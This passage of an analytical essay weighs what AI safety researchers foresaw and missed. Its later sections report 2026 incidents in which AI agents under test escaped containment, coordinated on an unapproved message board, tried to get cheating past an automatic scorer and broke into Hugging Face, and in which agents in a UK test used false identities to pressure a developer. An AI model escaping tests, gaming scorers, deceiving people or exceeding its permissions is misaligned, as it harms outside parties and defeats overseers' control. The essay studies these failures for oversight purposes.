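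By Lipset and Bence's standard, this is a success. The people Matthews met treated transformative AI as a serious possibility when prominent specialists were dismissing it. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some of those who were worried also risked their careers on the idea, which makes their warnings more convincing than if they had risked nothing.

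But Matthews credits them with being open to the possibility, not with making a particular forecast, and he says they disagreed about the risks. Olah, Askell and Shlegeris are also people whose speculation turned out well. Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as an example of this kind of speculation going badly wrong. Some of them were among the first members of the online community from which much of AI safety research grew. Matthews now works at Coefficient Giving, so he has an interest in the field's reputation, although his admission of error makes his account more credible.

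One reader accepted that people worried about AI had been right about its progress but doubted that they had made it any safer. Companies might have studied the inside of their models anyway, because customers want reliable products. The reader also pointed out that films had been warning about murderous computers since 1968. Such vague warnings have little value as forecasts, since nobody credits *2001: A Space Odyssey* with predicting the AI of 2026.

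### The charge that the field made things worse

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and now works on the theory of intelligent agents, published a much harsher account in 2026. He agrees that the people who worried about AI early understood its importance better than almost anyone, but argues that they set out to make safety advance faster than AI's abilities and then did the opposite.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI partly out of concern about AI. Open Philanthropy later granted OpenAI $30 million, about 3 percent of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. Ngo cites a report that OpenAI received only about $133 million of the pledges, which would make the grant more than a fifth of its donations. Ngo thinks people treated the race to build powerful AI as inevitable, decided that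 their own part in it hardly mattered, and became a large part of what drove it.

Ngo also thinks funders paid too much attention to prestige. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but did not make a grant for AI safety until 2015, partly because MIRI had no impressive endorsements. His later grants went mostly to famous institutions. Funders thus treated the field's founders much as academic journals had treated Randall Collins.

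Wei Dai, a long-standing member of the same community, replied that Ngo was too kind to MIRI. Dai said MIRI had itself planned for a small team to build a self-improving AI, so a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for that. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited a stated plan from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction and what a former MIRI employee had told him. Ngo thought Dai was probably overstating the point, and added that MIRI's plan began with basic theory, so it would do little damage if it failed. Another commenter said MIRI had by then largely moved on to AI with narrower tasks.

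Others questioned whether the field had any better option. One suggested that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that any successful warning about powerful AI would tempt some people to build it. If so, the bad result did not necessarily come from a mistake. Another reader, who had looked through court documents, noted that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had challenged Musk over OpenAI's plan to share its technology openly. An informed critic had therefore seen at least one danger in that plan early on.

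Ngo did not check his account with most of the people he names, and he admits that his criticism favours the kind of theory he now works on. His argument is weakest when it compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Google and others had the money and talent to build large models, and nobody can say how much later they would have done so.

Ngo's account qualifies Matthews's praise. Some of the people who predicted powerful AI then helped to build it, or paid others to, so they are partly responsible for the prediction coming true. Scholars in Soviet studies could not have brought down the Soviet Union by predicting its fall. If Ngo is right, AI safety researchers' most serious blind spot was their own influence on the companies they worried about.

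### The surprise of language models

Early safety researchers did not expect dangerous AI to arrive first as a popular chatbot. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a future in which the first AI to pass a threshold, such as being able to keep improving itself, might determine everyone's fate. If one AI pulls ahead suddenly, researchers can learn little from weaker versions, so it made sense for MIRI to concentrate on mathematical theory. Karnofsky instead expected AI to be a tool that answers questions, not an agent that acts.

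Events matched neither picture well. Companies released language models to the public and improved them step by step, so anyone could see what the weaker versions did. The models began as tools and became agents when companies gave them the means to act. By July 2026 they could break into other organisations' computers, but no single machine had taken control of anything.

Safety researchers had little reason to single out language models in 2015, because nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's models. In 2016 Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that people might build very capable AI without any fundamental new insight into intelligence. By 2021 Kokotajlo had described the path from text predictors to agents, and much of the field had already moved to experiments on large neural networks. The field's critics took longer to recognize what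 language models could do, and as late as 2024 Yann LeCun, who co-founded Facebook's AI laboratory, said that these models could not solve problems they had not been trained on.

Most safety researchers missed this possibility at first but changed course within a few years of seeing good evidence. Soviet specialists had the mortality figures for over a decade without concluding that the Soviet Union might not last. The difference may be due more to the evidence than to the researchers. Anyone can try a new language model in an afternoon, whereas a specialist who doubted that the Soviet Union would last had no comparable way to test that doubt.

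The researchers who saw the importance of large neural networks earliest were often the ones who built them. One commenter on Ngo's essay thought events had vindicated Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and Christiano more than anyone else of that period. Ngo agreed that their forecast was largely right, but not that it justified their research strategy, because he believes their work sped up AI development.

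An older and more general expectation has held up better than the early picture of how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky and others had argued that AI agents would pursue goals their makers did not intend, by methods nobody had thought of. Language models now do this when they find improper ways to earn a reward in training. But Yudkowsky and the others gave no date, and their expectation would have fitted many kinds of AI, so they deserve some credit, but less than if they had predicted language models or the year.

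### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills in which some tasks may have been impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. This account combines details from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

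| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and others going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the message board, but staff on call let the test continue |
| 8–13 July | The agents prepare and carry out the main attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
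| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that the agents it was running had caused it. By the time OpenAI realised, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

There had been warnings, and a few had dates. In June, Daily AI Bites' *METR Study* quoted METR's view of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents at work without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months. It identified the right danger and the right period, but it gave no probability and didn't predict whether a rogue deployment would happen. LEAP's ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks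 from AI*, covered cybercrime losses and harm caused by AI. Those subjects are close to what happened, but a forecast of cybercrime losses doesn't measure how likely a company is to lose control of its own agents.

Outsiders could have known that such an incident was possible, because they could see that AI was improving faster at hacking than forecasters had expected, and they knew that models cheat on tests. They could not have known about the message board or the June alert. Here access dependence kept outsiders ignorant, as it did when the Soviet archives were closed. But OpenAI's own staff had the evidence and did not see how serious it was. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Judging the staff on call fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

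At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get their cheating past it. Press reports had said they broke in to steal the answers to the test, but the agents already had a way to produce answers.

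The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' unedited reasoning, and took no payment. But Greenblatt explains that their agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. It left out OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to improve them, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators could therefore explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why the warnings in May and June had so little effect, which matters at least as much to anyone looking for a blind spot at OpenAI.

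Many AI safety researchers had expected agents to cheat and to escape from tests. The surprises were the details, such as hundreds of agents cooperating for days, and how long it took anyone at OpenAI to realise what the agents had done. An opinion piece carried in OODA Loop's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* is therefore too sweeping when it calls everyone responsible for advanced AI, including safety researchers, "completely unprepared".

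### The British test

Four days after OpenAI's admission, the UK AI Security Institute began a test that went wrong in a similar way. According to the institute's account, quoted in Willison (2026), agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge between 25 and 28 July took unapproved action against real people and organisations on the internet. Their attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

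The institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that agents misbehaved in 10 of the runs and took 19 unapproved actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. At that rate, about one run in twelve, a tester who made five runs would have a 65 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. The rate for Mythos 5 alone was probably higher, since the total includes models that behaved better.

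This time the testers themselves found the problem, on the last day of the test, and made it public in early August. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, quotes their description of the behaviour as "novel and potentially deceptive". In one case, agents created false identities to pressure a software developer, who refused to accept their code. Nobody outside the institute could have known about the test in advance, except perhaps the companies whose models it used.

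The incident is harder to call unforeseeable because by 25 July everyone in the field could have read that agents taking a hacking test had attacked a real company. The institute still ran its agents with access to the live internet and without the safety filters that companies put on their public models. Testers normally remove these filters to find out what a model can do. Internet access is harder to defend so soon after OpenAI's announcement, although four days is a short time for a government body to review its procedures.

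The same problem had occurred at other organisations. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

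Together these incidents suggest a limited blind spot. Researchers know that a model might escape, which is why they isolate their tests, but they seem to have trusted the isolation too much. They thought of a test as a way to discover whether a model was dangerous before it could do harm, and paid less attention to the harm it could do during the test. The incidents are not independent evidence of this, because the companies share some evaluators and learn from one another's methods.

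Both organisations then searched their old records for cases they had missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the British institute had scanned about 40,000 earlier test records by August and was building real-time monitoring. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

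Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence that there were no more. A search that detects only 70 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 24 percent of the time. The four known cases may also have been easier to detect than any that remain hidden. Claude was reviewing other Claude models, so it may have shared their blind spots.
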